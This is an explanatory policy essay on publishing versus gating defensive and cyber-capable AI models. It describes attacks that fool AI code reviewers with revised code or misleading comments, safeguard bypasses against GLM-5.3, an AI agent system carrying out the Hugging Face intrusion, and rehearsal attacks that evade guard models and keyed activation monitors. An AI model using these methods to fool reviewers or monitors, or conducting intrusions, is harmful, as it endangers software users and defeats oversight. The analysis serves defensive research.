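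Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for this access instead of publication because some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic lets assessors see that information and asks them to publish their evidence and conclusions. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, on narrower terms.

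OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The two arrangements differ in several ways:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each project |
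| Company's control over publication | Can require some redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
| What assessors may reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether it mattered to the findings | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than he had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that their access is much more restricted than promised. The projects can still give assessors more than downloaded weights would. TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, a Chinese news report, states that they may consult source code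 and training data as well as internal models.

Limits on publication have already kept important evidence from outside readers. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Readers know roughly what the missing evidence concerned,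 but they can't examine it and reach a different view.

That study was not about a defensive model, and a provider might need to redact less from a report on a phishing filter. But the most useful evidence in such a report would be examples of what the filter misses, and a provider would have good reason to remove them because they are also what an attacker would most like to have.

Independence is a further difficulty. A month before the team moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive had compared such assessors to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal powers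 that METR lacks. By contrast, Meta had no part in choosing Priyanshu, and nobody could have withdrawn his access to Prompt Guard once he had a copy.

The projects announced so far also largely leave out ordinary defensive models. Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither project would measure how much abuse or phishing a hosted classifier misses. LatchBio took this kind of measurement for Shieldstral with 73 requests, without anyone's permission.

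Embedded assessors could do such work, and with gradients and training data they could do it more thoroughly than LatchBio, but other teams would still have trouble checking the result. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic arrangement that repeatable tests and the assessors' expertise matter alongside access.

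## Models that review code and respond to intrusions

A model that reviews code can help attackers whether it is right or wrong. If it finds a flaw that nobody has fixed, an attacker can exploit it. Someone who wants to plant a flaw in a project can also check whether the model overlooks it, and so learn that the code may pass. Attackers gain little from a phishing filter's correct answers, because they already know which emails are phishing.

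| | Attacker planting code | Attacker seeking bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Useful result | The model misses a flaw | The model finds a flaw |
| Effect of a better model | Fewer planted flaws pass | The attacker finds more flaws |
| Defender's best reply | Add checks that the attacker cannot rehearse | Run the model first and install fixes quickly |

A developer who publishes a more accurate reviewer therefore hinders people who plant code and helps people who hunt for bugs.

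### Planting code that passes review

Programmers usually propose a change to shared software as a pull request, which someone reviews before the change is added to the project. AI reviewers now do part of the reviewing and explain what needs fixing, and a malicious contributor can use those explanations to work out what to change.

*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps an attacker to revise code in response to a reviewer's feedback. The tests used 159 publicly known vulnerabilities and reviewers that ran on two hosted models. Compared with the best attack that changed only descriptions or comments, an agent that revised its code over up to five rounds got exploitable code approved 2.5 times as often with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and 12.5 times as often with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These ratios don't show how often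 each reviewer failed, since 12.5 times a low approval rate can still be low. Five rounds is far too few for a rate limit to matter.

A provider could return only "approved" or "rejected", but honest contributors also need the explanations. Gong and colleagues cite a test on 100 rejected code changes in which AI agents solved the problem 21% of the time when given an explanation and 8% when given only the verdict.

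Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, tested whether misleading code comments could hide a flaw from four AI reviewers. The attack succeeded against each reviewer for more than 90% of 125 flaws of one common type. Two of the reviewers are small open-weight models. The other two run on GPT-4o and its smaller version, which are now old, so current reviewers may do better.

The attack needed the reviewer's explanations and at most 61 reviews for each piece of code, but it never used any model's weights. It assumed the attacker ran the reviewer locally, with no rate limit or abuse monitoring.

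Moving the reviewer to a provider's servers would not make this rehearsal much harder. Attackers searching for a way past a hosted filter are held back mainly by flagged queries, which can lose them accounts. But the provider of a code reviewer can hardly punish customers for submitting faulty code, because they pay it to find faults. Nearly identical submissions don't look suspicious either, since programmers often revise and resubmit their code. If a review costs $1 (an invented price), the longest search costs $61 and the attacker loses no accounts.

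If someone later discovers the planted flaw, a provider that hosts the model and kept its logs can at least search them for the account used to rehearse it. The logs might help the police, or deter a contributor whose account is traceable, but the code could be running on many machines by the time the flaw is found.

Some defences in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's tests worked without keeping the model secret. Telling the reviewer to distrust comments gave limited protection. Removing comments that the reviewer could not verify, or analysing the code without comments in a separate run, worked much better. Human readers and older programs that check code by fixed rules could also still detect the flaws. A project that adds such checks, or a second AI reviewer to which the attack does not transfer, can catch flaws that the public model missed. Human maintainers are especially hard to rehearse against,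 because a contributor whose changes keep failing review will attract attention.

Published evidence that criminals already do this is thin. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports Amazon's warning that attackers who publish malicious software packages are "beginning to probe AI-based code systems". Wes (2026), in *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer*, a post for the security company AlphaHunt, judges that attackers now combine malicious packages with abuse of AI-assisted review. Both warnings come from companies that sell security products or services, and neither establishes how often a malicious package gets past an AI reviewer, so the laboratory results are a better reason for concern for now.

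### Finding bugs before defenders fix them

An attacker seeking bugs can run the model on the target's code, as a defender would, and hope to find them first. This does not require fooling the model. Open-source projects are the easiest targets because anyone can download their code.

Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its fix, and open-source projects often publish the corrected code before they send users the update. Security specialists call this delay the patch gap. It is part of the exposure window, but by then the defender has already noticed and fixed the flaw.

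Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, could exploit this gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model produced a working attack on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, using only what was public when each version came out. Each attack would have stolen files from a user who merely visited the attacker's page.

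Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The team gave the model up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. Preparing the experiment cost much more, bringing the total spent on Firefox to more than $100,000, or about $17,000 for each version the team beat. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that preparation, but only once.

The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. That should make later attacks of this kind harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because an attempt with better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

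The team used GLM-5.3 through hosted services, including Z.ai's own, and didn't need to run it privately. The team described the task as a security exercise, and no provider refused. A stricter provider might have refused, but an attacker could then have moved to a private copy.

Closed models can do the same work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. At least the strongest models can therefore now work out what a fix changed even when the source code is secret.

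Releasing updates more often shortens the gap. Suppose a project publishes fixes evenly over time and sends each one out in its next regular release. If releases are T days apart and an attacker needs a days to build an exploit, where a is less than T, the exploit works before the release for an average of:

average head start = (T − a)² / 2T

| Time between releases | Exploit takes 2 days | Exploit takes 12 hours |
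|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 12.1 days | 13.5 days |
| 7 days | 1.8 days | 3.0 days |
| 2 days | None | 0.6 days |

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Moving from monthly to weekly releases removes most of the attacker's head start, but faster attackers keep more of it. The real head start is longer than the table shows because some fixes wait in test versions and many users install updates late. Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. Open-source projects would then get less outside review of those fixes.

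### How far open models trail closed ones

Defenders with access to the strongest hosted models can find flaws that attackers with open models will not find until later. How much later depends on how far open models trail hosted ones on cyber tasks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

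The other test simulated attacks on whole networks. In the simulation AISI describes most fully, a model had to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer of these simulations and none included defenders.

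The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt on a network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude, although repetition won't help with steps that the weaker model can never complete.

Other assessments broadly agree. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that by October the best open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability was GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the leading closed models. These estimates come from different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap widened between June and October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts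 the average gap in general ability at four months since January 2026, so open models may be somewhat further behind on cyber tasks than overall.

A single average also hides differences between tasks. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages of building an exploit, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on another benchmark, for finding known vulnerabilities, and beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The gap between open and closed models may therefore be smaller for finding flaws than for exploiting them, which would help both code reviewers and attackers looking for bugs.

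Cantina's apex-flash-1, from October 2026, is one of the open-weight models now available for security work. The measured gaps all come from general-purpose models, so they may not apply to a specialised one.

AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Its value depends on how quickly they fix the vulnerabilities they find. Participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders, used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. To fix 10,000 before open models caught up, maintainers would have to fix about 2,500 a month if the gap were four months, or 1,400 a month if it were seven. Users would still have to install the fixes, and the long life of the Log4j flaw suggests that some never will.

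### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion into part of the company's systems. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and the attacker then stole credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend. An AI agent system carried out the whole attack. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring helped detect the attack by connecting separate warning signs.

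The company then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the log to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, running on its own hardware, to reconstruct the intrusion's timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials had to leave its systems.

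When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model the attacker had used. Fortune (2026) later reported that the attack had come from OpenAI's models between 9 and 13 July, and that most of their roughly 17,600 actions had failed. Hugging Face's defenders were therefore using an open model to investigate closed models' actions, while safeguards prevented them from using hosted models for the work.

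Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open models, but it only advised defenders to test a capable model on their own hardware before an incident, and it said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. Its choice of model, GLM-5.2, also has independent support. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it on par with leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities.

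GLM-5.2's willingness to comply made it useful to the investigators, and also makes it useful to attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

An intruder can also rehearse against a model that investigates intrusions. Someone with a private copy of GLM-5.2 could generate logs of a planned attack and see which decoys mislead the analysis. This was probably not a danger in July, since Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 only after the attack, when the hosted models had refused. Now that the company has named the model, a future attacker could prepare for it. The rehearsal would be incomplete, because the analysis depends on the company's instructions to the model and on other records that the intruder can't see. A defender could make the rehearsal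 even less reliable by having a second model analyse the same log.

### Access for vetted defenders

A provider can avoid refusing honest defenders by checking who they are and relaxing the safeguards for those it approves. Project Glasswing gives defenders access to a stronger model than any they could download, and the provider can withdraw that access if someone abuses it. Axios reported in August that Z.ai was similarly limiting access to GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Z.ai later published the weights, which ended any control it had over who used them.

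For someone responding to an intrusion, the choices compare roughly like this:

| | Ordinary hosted model | Hosted model with vetted access | Open-weight model run in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses real attack material | May refuse | Yes, within the agreed terms | Usually |
| Attack data leaves the organisation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preparation before an incident | An account | An application and approval | Hardware and testing |
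| Cyber ability | High, but limited by safeguards | Highest | Several months behind |

Vetted access would have prevented the refusals that Hugging Face met, but it would not have kept the stolen credentials in-house. It also depends on the provider's judgement of who counts as a defender. A large software company can easily show why it needs access, but a small charity may not have applied before it discovers an intrusion, and it probably doesn't have the hardware to run GLM-5.2. Its practical option may be to use a security firm that already has vetted access or can run the model itself.

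Gating a model has a clear advantage over publishing it when attackers are looking for bugs, because defenders get the findings first. Gating helps much less when attackers are trying to plant code, because a project that uses the gated model as its public reviewer passes the model's feedback to anyone who submits a change.

### Whether to publish cyber-capable weights

People who want the most capable weights withheld point out that nobody can recall weights once they are released. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", although it values open models and does not propose withholding all of them.

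Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for this kind of reason and has criticised Z.ai for releasing GLM-5.3 without comparable protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but never worked against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic's researchers ran the comparison, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI's finding about GLM-5.2 supports the same conclusion. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

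In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that restriction does more harm than good because defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe wants closed models to be widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, and expects serious attackers to avoid monitored services. This plan depends on monitoring that can distinguish attackers from defenders, which the safeguards that Hugging Face encountered could not do.

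Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open models. Saxe concedes that this would give attackers more capability "in the shadows" but thinks Chinese models running commands on servers throughout democratic countries would be a greater danger. This argument is about who controls the models everyone depends on, so evidence about exploits cannot settle it. Saxe's other claim, that AI had so far mostly improved existing methods of attack, dates from 1 July, before GLM-5.3 and the results on Firefox.

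Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, made a similar claim in early autumn and later had to revisit it. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. When he made this argument, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, with little public sign of the disaster some people had predicted. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some called "Black October".

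In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier view but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert now thinks "fine" is too mild a word for an expensive and turbulent period for the software industry, and gives more credit to people who warned of instability without predicting catastrophe. Lambert also stresses that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal using the Firefox exploits, for example, would still have had to get people to visit the page.

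The October disclosures are hard to interpret because they include only vulnerabilities that somebody has reported. A surge may mean that defenders are using AI well, that attackers are about to exploit flaws faster than anyone can fix them, or both. Counts of successful attacks would be better evidence, although we would still need to know which attackers used open models.

How much publishing a model helps attackers also depends on what they can already download. Withholding a model no stronger than GLM-5.3 would now deny attackers very little, and it would leave defenders who need a private copy with one fewer option. Publishing a model as strong as the best hosted ones would help attackers much more, because vetted defenders would lose their head start while many of the flaws they found may still be unfixed.

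## When publishing helps and what can stay secret

People argued over whether to publish the workings of ciphers and software long before they argued over model weights. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out the best-known rule in 1883. As Petitcolas (2023) restates it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a cipher's security must depend only on its key, the secret value that its users choose, and its designers should assume that the enemy knows everything else. Kerckhoffs also wanted keys to be easy to change. Petitcolas draws the wider lesson that any secret can leak, so a security system should have few secrets that are all easy to replace.

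Kerckhoffs's principle is advice about design, and a designer can follow it without publishing anything. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they consider it risky at best to rely on secrecy as the main protection.

A good cipher protects messages even from someone who knows how it works, as long as they lack the key. This principle fits a classifier badly, because a classifier has no separate key and anyone who has its weights can search them for blind spots. Treating the weights as the key doesn't solve the problem, because they are expensive to replace and replacing them may not help much. A new cipher key makes the old one useless for new messages, but when Nasr and colleagues retrained Google's file-type model, 35% of the altered files that fooled one copy also fooled another.

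### When openness helps both sides equally

The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in 2002 that opening a system should, in ideal conditions, help attackers and defenders equally. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* starts from a finding about software testing. Testers find the obvious flaws first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next hour of use or attack will expose a flaw is roughly:

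E = K / t

K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Now suppose that closing the system makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Attackers find the remaining flaws λ times more slowly, but the testers have also done only t/λ hours' worth of testing, so more flaws remain. The two effects cancel:

E = (1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t

Suppose K is 1 and testers spend 10,000 hours on an open program. An attacker will then need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If closing the program makes flaws five times harder to find, the same 10,000 hours of testing removes only as many flaws as 2,000 hours would on the open program. An attacker with open access could then find a remaining flaw in 2,000 hours, but an attacker without it needs five times as long, which is again 10,000 hours.

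Anderson's later restatement, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, lists the assumptions: the system has many independent flaws, people find them at random, and developers fix each one immediately. None of these fully holds for defensive models. Attackers use gradients instead of searching at random, and organisations that run open-weight models often keep old versions for months or years.

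The argument also needs secrecy to slow the testers as much as the attackers. A provider's own staff have the weights whether or not anyone else does. If they test for a hours and outsiders for b hours, the attacker's expected search takes (a + b)/K hours on an open system and (λa + b)/K on a closed one. With K at 1 and λ at 5, that gives:

| Testing by the provider | Testing by outsiders | Attacker's search, open | Attacker's search, closed |
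|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 100,000 hours | 100,100 hours | 100,500 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 11,000 hours | 51,000 hours |

Anderson expected software to resemble the first row, because tens of thousands of outside users test a popular program. A specialised classifier with few outside testers is closer to the second row. Publishing its weights would leave attackers better off unless it raised outside testing from 1,000 hours to 41,000. AI agents could supply those hours cheaply, but the provider could run the same agents on its private copy.

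Anderson also describes a case where defenders can hardly make progress. Suppose a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, or 0.1% of the total, and is very unlikely to have found the one the attacker uses. Testing barely reduces the number of flaws, so λ no longer cancels, and an attacker takes five times as long to find a flaw in a closed system that is five times harder to search.

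Many classifiers probably resemble this case, as the 2023 attack on Chrome's image classifier suggests. However, a classifier's flaws are often related, so one repair can remove many of them, as retraining did in the same tests. Nobody knows how many repairs would make a new search for flaws much harder, and Anderson's argument supports publication only if that number is small.

### When secrecy wears out

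In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security at the White House, asked why military planners value secrecy while many software specialists distrust it. He attributes much of the difference to how often attackers can try. A hidden defence works best against a first attack. It works much less well if attackers can easily probe it many times and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire adds that people who attack computer systems also share what they learn with each other.

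In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), the security researcher Dave Aitel objected that anyone with one copy of a program can attack it as many times as they need. His point applies to any model an attacker can download or install, including open-weight models. Swire replied that unlimited attacks aren't possible when the software runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. His reply applies to a hosted model whose provider limits queries.

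By Swire's reasoning, keeping a hosted model's weights secret protects it much less if the provider offers a free scoring service, as OpenAI does, than if attackers see only refusals. Swire's model ranks each factor only as high or low, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out, so it can't be used to quantify the difference.

Swire also says the value of disclosure depends on who needs the information. An army can identify its own people and order them to install a better defence, so it can improve its defences without telling the enemy. Disclosure does more good when there are many independent users and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or order them to act. Small organisations that would use an open-weight filter fit this description. However, because nobody can order them to update, they also leave attackers old versions to exploit.

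### When hiding a classifier harms its owner

Secrecy can also make honest people behave in ways that the classifier handles badly. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a bank that uses a classifier to approve loans. Applicants change what they can, such as how much they ask to borrow, to improve their chances. The bank expects this and sets a stricter standard to compensate. If it publishes the rule, applicants know exactly what to change. If it hides the rule, they have to guess it from other people's approvals and refusals. Ghalme and colleagues define:

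price of opacity = error rate with the rule hidden − error rate with the rule public

A positive price means that hiding the rule causes the bank to make more mistakes. Small errors in applicants' guesses can have large effects. Applicants change only as much as they think they must to get just over the line, so a slightly wrong guess leaves many of them just short of it.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule must raise the bank's error rate if it changes the outcome for more than twice the share of applicants that the public rule gets wrong. Suppose the public rule gives the wrong outcome for 4% of applicants, and hiding it changes the outcome for 10%. At most 4 of those 10 percentage points can be corrections, so at least 6 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

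In a test on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from. The increase was still about 4 points when each applicant had 4,096 examples. Hiding the rule can also lower the error rate.

In this model, hiding the rule changes the outcome only for people who would have been approved if it were public. Secrecy hurts the bank when most of these people are creditworthy and helps it when most are not. For a phishing filter, the creditworthy applicants correspond to honest senders whose newsletters keep landing in the spam folder. The people trying hardest to learn the filter's rule are attackers, and its owner wants them to guess wrong. The loan applicants also couldn't test a changed application before submitting it, but an attacker with a private copy of the filter can test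 thousands of emails.

The result is therefore a better argument for telling honest users the rules than for publishing weights. A platform can publish its policy on abusive posts, and an AI code reviewer can explain why it rejected a change, while the model stays private. Attackers can use those explanations too, as they did in the tests on AI code reviewers, but they don't get a copy of the model to search for weaknesses offline.

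### The break-even condition

All three arguments compare what publication gives attackers with what it gives defenders, and the balance varies by field. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn that disclosing software flaws often favours defence but that nobody can assume the same of AI research. It depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway. For a defensive model, publication pays when:

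F + W > R

F is the loss prevented because outsiders find flaws and someone fixes them. W is the loss prevented because more organisations can use the model, and R is the loss added because attackers rehearse more.

In this invented example, 1,000 organisations use a hosted filter and each faces 1,000 attacks a year. Attackers rehearse 2% of their attacks. The filter misses 52% of those and 2% of the rest, so 30 attacks a year get through at each organisation. Another 500 organisations can't use the hosted filter, and each have an old one that misses 250 attacks a year.

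The provider then publishes the weights, and all 500 install the model. If criminals rehearsed no more than before, each would let through 220 fewer attacks, so W is 110,000. Outside testers find enough flaws to lower the miss rate by one percentage point for both kinds of attack. That prevents 10 attacks a year at each of the 1,500 organisations, so F is 15,000. Each percentage point added to the share of attacks that criminals rehearse adds 7,500 successes across all the organisations. Publication therefore reduces the total number of successful attacks if the share rehearsed, initially 2%, rises by less than 16.7 percentage points and so stays below 18.7%.

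Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most:

| Assumption | Publication pays if attackers rehearse less than |
|---|---|
| As above | 18.7% |
| Outsiders' findings lead to no repairs | 16.7% |
| Repairs don't affect unrehearsed attacks but cut the success of rehearsed ones from 52% to 27% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 new organisations install the model instead of 500 | 26.0% |
| The new organisations' old filter missed 100 attacks a year instead of 250 | 8.7% |
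| No new organisations install it | 4.0% |

In this example, whether publication helps depends mainly on the organisations that gain access to the model. If there were none, almost any increase in rehearsal would make publication a mistake. Repairing ordinary misses makes little difference, because the filter missed only 2% of unrehearsed attacks to begin with. Repairs that make the model harder to beat after rehearsal matter much more, but researchers have found these the hardest to achieve.

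Real values of F may be lower than the example assumes. Hall and colleagues repeat the security specialist Bruce Schneier's caution that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix it promptly. W is easier to estimate before release, because a developer can ask organisations why they don't use the hosted version and what they use instead. The share of attacks that criminals would rehearse is the hardest to estimate, and the developer may learn it only after publishing, when it is too late to withdraw the weights.

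### What can stay secret

A developer can also publish some parts of a defence and keep others private, or choose who gets access and when:

| Arrangement | What attackers can rehearse | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights, private policy or threshold | The model, with guessed settings | The model, but not a deployment's decisions |
| Public first check, private second check | The first check | The first check |
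| Public method and base model, secret key | Copies with other keys | The method's average performance |
| Access for chosen researchers | Only what ordinary users can, unless access leaks | Approved researchers can check whatever the terms allow |
| Delayed release | Little at first, then everything published | The same, after a delay |

Kerckhoffs wanted keys to be replaceable, which gives a useful test for the first three. A good secret is easy for the defender to change and hard for attackers to work out, and changing it makes old evasive inputs fail.

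### Private policies and thresholds

A deployer can change a threshold in seconds, and an attacker with the public weights can work out the new one almost as quickly. The attacker can score each test email before sending it. If an email that scores 0.50 gets through, the threshold is at least 0.50, and the attacker next sends one that scores 0.75. Each email halves the remaining range, so seven are enough to find the threshold to within 0.01. This works if the deployment runs the public model unchanged, has no other checks, and lets the attacker see which emails arrive, for example through a mailbox the attacker controls there. An attacker who can't do this can still aim for a score low enough to pass any threshold the deployer could reasonably use.

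A written policy is harder to guess than a single number. But an attacker can rehearse against many likely policies, including published ones such as OpenAI's teen safety policies, and keep the inputs that pass all of them. The attacker is then uncertain only about rules that are unusual in substance. Hiding those rules also makes it difficult for honest users to follow them, an effect that Ghalme and colleagues measured for loans.

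Even a threshold that attackers never discover may not stop altered inputs, since the earlier tests of new thresholds gave opposite results. A private threshold is therefore a poor main defence, though it takes little effort to add to other defences.

### A private second check

A second check by a private model helps most if it examines everything the public model passes, because an attacker then has to beat both models and can rehearse against only the public one. Chrome's original server check examined only pages that the browser had flagged, so it gave no protection against pages the browser had missed.

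In McKenzie and colleagues' attack on a chain of filters, keeping attackers from querying the filters cut their success by about half, but a third of attacks still got through.

Running a second model on every input may cost too much, but checking a random sample can still shorten the exposure window. If a private model examines 5% of the emails that the public model passes and catches half of the evasive ones it examines, it will catch one evasive email in 40 on average. When an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 organisations that share their findings, one of them will almost certainly catch it early in the campaign, although the first victims get no protection. Sampling does little to stop an attacker who needs only one success, so it works best against attackers who rely on reusing one evasive email. These attackers also gain most from public weights.

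Outsiders can test the public model on its own, but not together with the deployer's private check. The deployer could let an auditor measure how much the check adds without revealing how it works.

### A detector with a secret key

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) apply Kerckhoffs's principle to a detector more directly in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*. Their system monitors a hosted chatbot for harmful responses. As the chatbot writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. The provider uses a secret key to pick a random direction in the space of these activations, then fine-tunes the chatbot so that its activations line up with that direction when a response breaks the rules and point the opposite way when it doesn't.

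To check a response, the provider measures how closely the activations align with the secret direction, giving more weight to later parts of the response. It flags the response if the score is above a threshold. Two random directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so an attacker who picks a different direction as the key learns very little about the real one.

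The attackers in the test knew the base model and the whole method, but not the key. They could build their own keyed copies and search for prompts that produced harmful responses without setting off the detector. Aremu and colleagues compared their detector with two open guard models and a probe, a simple detector that looks for signs of harm in the activations without using a key. Each detector wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless responses. The table shows the results for an automated attack called AutoDAN, with and without rehearsal against a substitute detector:

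| Detector | Harmful responses missed, no rehearsal | Missed after rehearsal on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Probe without a key | 75% | 93% |
| Keyed detector | 68% | 37% |

Aremu and colleagues emphasise the last column, where attackers rehearsed against a substitute and the keyed detector missed 37% of responses, less than half as many as any other detector. But it missed 68% when attackers didn't rehearse. A sensible attacker would skip the rehearsal, so 68% is a better guide to the protection.

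Rehearsal can also do more against the open guard models than the table shows, because the researchers rehearsed on a smaller Qwen guard model when an attacker could have downloaded the exact models. If the attacker rehearses on an exact copy with the same settings, every response that passes in rehearsal also passes in deployment. The fairest comparison is therefore between 68% for the keyed detector and 100% for an open guard model that the attacker has copied. The key appears to remove the advantage of rehearsal, but the detector remains weak against this attack.

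Using more substitutes didn't help the attackers. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts evaded four keyed copies at once, and 6 of those 16 (37.5%) also evaded a fifth copy with a different key. That rate is almost the same as with one substitute, although a sample of 16 leaves a wide margin of error. Aremu and colleagues suspect that some responses produce a weak signal under any key, in which case changing the key wouldn't prevent these evasions.

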